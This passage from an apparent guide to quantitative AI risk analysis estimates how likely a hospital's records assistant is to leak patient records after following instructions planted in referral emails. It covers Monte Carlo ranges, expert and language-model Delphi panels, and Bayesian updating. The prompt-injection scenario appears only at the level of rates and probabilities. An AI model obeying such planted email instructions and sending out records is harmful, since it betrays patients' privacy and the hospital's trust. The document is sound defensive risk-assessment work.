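If the 0.3 expected events are spread evenly over twelve months, each month has a 2.5% chance of one. The chance of getting through all twelve without an event is then 0.975^12, or 73.8%. Dividing the year into days instead gives 74.1%, and as the intervals get shorter, the result approaches e^(−0.3), which is also 74.1%. The remaining 26% is the probability of at least one event. This probability is almost the same as the expected count when the count is small, but approaches 100% as the count grows. Three expected events, for example, give a probability of 95%.

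The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. Repeated attempts often depend on one another, and thefts can too. If an attacker who finds a working email always uses it three times, the 0.3 expected thefts a year come from only 0.1 expected such attackers, and the probability of at least one theft falls to about 10%.

The Open Group also assumes that the factors are independent of each other, which is doubtful for AI systems. When someone publishes a working injection, more people try it and more of them succeed. Suppose this happens in one year out of ten and raises attempts from 10 to 50 and the chance of success from 5% to 30%, while the chance of reaching the harm stays at 60%. The table compares two ways of calculating the result.

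| Method | Expected events per year | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average each factor first, then multiply | 0.63 | 47% |
| Calculate each kind of year, then average | 1.17 | 33% |

The second method is right, because averaging first underestimates the number of thefts and overestimates the chance of having any. This happens because most of the thefts occur together in the bad years. If something identifiable would change several factors at once, the hospital should make separate estimates for years with and without it.

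### Ranges

The hospital's figure of 10 attempts is an estimate. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* tells analysts to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, with a 5% chance that the value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

The hospital can get such a range by breaking the number of attempts into parts that are easier to judge. Suppose it receives 20,000 referral emails a year, and the security officer thinks that between one in 10,000 and one in 400 will contain hidden instructions. That makes 2 to 50 attempts a year. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of a theft is about 6% with 2 attempts and 78% with 50.

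People's ranges are often too narrow. The Open Group recommends a test from Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement. The officer imagines choosing between two bets that could each win $1,000, one that the true number of attempts falls within the range and one that a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An officer who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

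Even a range as wide as 6% to 78% can be useful, depending on the decision. The Open Group considers an estimate precise enough when more precision wouldn't change what anyone does. Suppose the hospital's board accepts at most a 5% chance of this theft per year. The whole range is above 5%, so the hospital has to act whether the true figure is 10% or 70%.

Without the email tool, the same 2 to 50 attempts a year give a probability between 0.3% and about 7%, which exceeds the board's limit only above about 34 attempts. The hospital could therefore remove the tool now and count suspicious emails for a few months before spending money on anything else.

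### Monte Carlo simulation

The chance of success and the chance of reaching the harm are uncertain too. Combining the low ends of all three ranges gives a result that is too extreme, because all three are unlikely to be low at once. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing a random value from each range, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the range to report.

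The documentation for pyfair, an open-source program for FAIR calculations, illustrates the method with three draws. In the first, 35,040 loss events at $198 each cost about $6.9 million. The other two come to $3.9 million and $2.6 million. A real estimate would need far more draws.

For the records assistant, suppose the 90% ranges are 2 to 50 attempts, a 2% to 12.5% chance of success and a 40% to 90% chance of reaching the harm. The assessor also has to choose a distribution, which specifies how likely the values within each range are. With a log-normal distribution, 2 to 10 attempts are as likely as 10 to 50. If the three inputs are independent, the simulated probability of a theft ranges from about 4% to 86%. The median is still 26%, but the average is 33% because the probability can rise much further above the median than it can fall below it. The average is the better choice if the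 hospital can report only one number.

Repeating the calculation with one input fixed at its middle value shows how much the hospital would gain by finding out that input exactly.

| Input the hospital knows exactly | Range for the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 86% |
| Attempts per year (10) | 10% to 56% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (5%) | 6% to 79% |
| Chance that a success reaches the harm (60%) | 5% to 85% |

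The number of attempts matters most here, so the hospital should count planted emails before it pays for a larger test of the model. The number of attempts won't matter most for every system. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, success and damage contributed about equally to the uncertainty in their nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The input that causes the most uncertainty isn't necessarily the best one to change. The chance of reaching the harm adds the least uncertainty in the table, yet the hospital can cut it from 60% to 3% by removing one tool. The hospital has much less control over how many people send it malicious emails.

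### Asking experts

The FAIR Institute's *Assessing and Addressing AI Risks* suggests getting inputs from past incidents and near misses, industry benchmarks and expert assessments. Incident records are incomplete, and benchmarks rarely cover systems like the hospital's, so experts often have to supply the missing inputs.

The usual way to ask experts for estimates is a Delphi study, in which they make estimates separately, see a summary of one another's reasons, and then revise. Murray and colleagues used a version called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to make them less overconfident than asking everyone for a 90% range. The experts then discussed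 their reasons in an online workshop and each made a second estimate alone.

Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part, and a single scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI capability required up to 50 estimates from each. A hospital could use the same procedure on a smaller scale, with the security officer, a doctor, the person who runs the mail server and an outside tester each estimating three numbers.

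Judging the experts' accuracy is harder. Murray and colleagues couldn't compare the estimates with the truth, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so only some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value the researchers had supplied and gave an estimate a third as large.

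Nobody seems to have published a test of how often security experts' 90% ranges contain the true rate of attacks on AI systems. Until someone does, the hospital should assume that its experts' ranges are too narrow, as such ranges usually are.

### Asking language models

A Delphi study typically takes three to four months, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had it make estimates in each. In the full procedure, a model also acts as mediator and summarises the arguments between rounds.

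The estimates were tested on three hacking benchmarks with known results. The simulated experts saw how often other AI agents succeeded and had to estimate the success rate of an agent that had been left out. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Simply using the average success rate of the other agents was off by 12 to 20 points.

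The models' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. An assessor who put these ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation would probably get a result that looks far too certain.

The good average results also depended on the model recognising the systems. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and truth on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so higher estimates tended to go with lower true values. A model's training data probably includes a lot about well-known AI agents and nothing about the hospital's records assistant, so its estimates for the hospital may be closer in accuracy to those made with the names hidden.

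Estimates from five roles played by one model aren't independent. Estimates from different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. The hospital would learn more from using models from two companies than from adding roles to one model. It should also record the first round of estimates, because the later agreement hides how uncertain the estimates were.

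Models' estimates are closer to those of human experts for probabilities than for counts. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the estimated increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. This is a problem for the hospital because its most uncertain input is a count.

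Agreement with humans is also a modest standard, because human panels can disagree with each other. On another set of questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

Models can still help find badly worded questions. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, the background information included a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran the test again. GPT-5.1's estimate was then within 6% of the human experts' median. A hospital could test its questions on a model before asking doctors.

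### A method built for AI-assisted attackers

The most detailed published procedure for turning such judgements into AI risk estimates concerns criminals who use AI, and not attacks on AI systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps of the attack and the damage.
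3. Estimate these values for a world in which attackers get no help from AI.
4. Choose a benchmark that indicates how much help a given AI model could provide.
5. Ask experts how each value would change with that help.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fourth and fifth steps connect test results to probabilities. The researchers pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts what the chance of success would be if it were the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve. Drawing a line through the answers gives an estimate for any new model with a known benchmark score, without reconvening the experts for each release.

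The line is least certain for the hardest tasks, where it matters most. In an earlier study of this kind, people estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware, starting from a 25% chance without AI. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with models. The human and simulated panels' average estimates ranged from about 27% to 34% for the easiest task, but from 38% to 82% for the hardest.

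Murray and colleagues tried several ways of validating the method. They sent twelve probabilities to an expert reviewer after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that a reviewer reads the numbers and notices large errors, but it can't show that the other nine were right. They also found that replacing one benchmark with another that measures similar skills changed a model's estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. As they acknowledge, two consistent methods can both be wrong. They would like to register predictions in advance and compare them with later experiments.

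Much of this carries over to attacks on AI systems. The hospital can define scenarios by attacker, target and route, break each into steps, and collect ranges from several people. The estimates for AI-assisted attackers also apply directly to the hospital, since someone with a better AI model can write better prompt injections and send more of them.

The hospital needs a different kind of benchmark because its AI model is the target. The benchmark should test how well that model resists planted instructions, and a better score should lower the estimate instead of raising it. The hospital could ask its experts, "If attackers succeed 3% of the time on this benchmark, what share of planted emails would our assistant follow?" Answering this requires less extrapolation than predicting a ransomware attack from a hacking puzzle, because the benchmark measures nearly the same behaviour. A test with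 the hospital's own emails would be even better.

The third step is harder to transfer because Murray and colleagues had years of data on ransomware and fraud, and no comparable record exists for planted emails. Their method also leaves out some dependence between factors, such as more criminals attempting an attack when it succeeds more often, and they think it probably underestimates rare, very large losses. The hospital's estimate would have both problems, and the probable underestimate of large losses is another reason to estimate the theft of many records separately from the theft of one.

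### What a quiet year is worth

The Open Group calls the absence of events "data – of sorts". A year without a known theft therefore gives some evidence about how likely theft is, and we can calculate how much.

The 3/*n* limit for tests in which no attack succeeds also applies to years without a theft. If thefts happen at a rate of *r* per system per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* system-years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

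| Experience without a theft | Upper bound on thefts per year | Upper bound on yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 system-year | 3 | 95% |
| 10 system-years | 0.3 | 26% |
| 60 system-years (20 hospitals for 3 years) | 0.05 | 5% |

One year without a known theft at one hospital therefore rules out almost nothing. It would take ten such years to show that the rate is probably no higher than the 0.3 in the example. Hospitals could reach that bound sooner by pooling their records, but only if their assistants are comparable. Twenty hospitals that use the same model and filters could all fall to the same new attack, so a year without thefts at all twenty is weaker evidence than twenty independent years. The bound also assumes that every theft is detected. If hospitals detect only half of them, it doubles to 6/*n*.

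The bound leaves out everything else the hospital knows. To include it, the security officer can use Bayes' rule. The officer lists several possible rates with a probability for each, multiplies each probability by the chance of a quiet year at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Possible thefts per year | Belief before | Chance of a quiet year | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
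| 0.05 | 25% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 74% | 58% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 5% |

The quiet year is strong evidence against the highest rate but barely distinguishes between the other two. It lowers the average probability of a theft in the following year from 36% to 21%, or to 26% if the hospital would notice only half of all thefts.

The hospital can make its estimate more precise by counting failed attempts. If it finds 16 planted emails in a year, none of which led to a theft, the underlying rate of attempts is probably between 9 and 26 a year, instead of between 2 and 50. With the other inputs unchanged, the range for the yearly probability of a theft narrows from 6–78% to about 24–54%, which is higher than many people would expect after a year without a theft.

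### When to estimate again

If a system has changed since a year without attacks, that year is weak evidence that future attacks are unlikely. The hospital should make a new estimate after any of these changes, starting with the inputs in the second column.

| Change | Inputs to estimate first |
|---|---|
| A new tool, such as web search | Chance that a success reaches the harm |
| A new data source, such as staff calendars | Attempts, if outsiders can write to it, and the chance of reaching the harm |
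| A new user group, such as contractors | Attempts |
| A new model, or a new version of the old one | Chance of success |
| A newly published attack | Attempts and chance of success |

Removing a filter or an approval step belongs on the list too. The hospital should also make a new estimate every year even if nothing on its side has changed, because attackers change. Murray and colleagues warn that data on cybercrime may be out of date after a year.

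The hospital can make a new estimate quickly if it has kept its inputs and reasons. When only the model changes, someone can repeat the email test, replace the 5% and run the simulation again. Language models also make it easy to repeat a whole panel. Lorenz and Fritz reran a study of sea-level rise with newer measurements, which lowered the estimates by 11% to 28%.

### False precision

The obvious objection to this method is that the three factors are guesses, so their product is also a guess. Writing it as 26% makes it look like a measurement, whereas readers can recognize a label like "high" as an opinion.

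Some published models overstate their precision. Karim and colleagues calculate a risk score of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot. They explain that the scores are only for comparison and don't correspond to money or physical damage, but seven digits still suggest more precision than the default inputs can support. Under the Open Group's rule, a result can't have more significant digits than its least precise input. Each input in the hospital's example has one significant digit, so even 26% is too exact. The board should hear "roughly one in four, and it could be under one in ten or over three in four".

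The objection is weaker as an argument for scores, because scores depend on the same guesses. To score the records assistant 7.0 on the OWASP form, someone had to judge who would attack, how hard it would be and whether anyone would notice. The form then gave all eight answers equal weight, an assumption nobody at the hospital chose. A colleague who thinks 10 attempts is far too low can replace it with 30, which raises the probability from 26% to 59%. They can't revise a 7.0 in a comparable way, and no outcome could prove it wrong.

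Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then find out exactly where they disagree. But they advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions yet. This caution seems right for the hospital too, at least for the absolute probability. A score is enough to decide which of fifty threats to discuss first, but a probability is worth the extra work when the hospital has to decide how much to spend or whether to switch something off.

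Comparisons between two versions of a system are more reliable than the probability estimated for either one, because the least certain inputs cancel out. Removing the email tool cuts the chance that a successful attack leads to theft from 60% to 3%. This prevents 95% of the expected thefts by planted email, whether there are 2 attempts a year or 50, and whether the model follows 1% of them or 20%. To decide whether to keep the tool, the hospital mainly needs accurate estimates of the 60% and the 3%, and it can test both.
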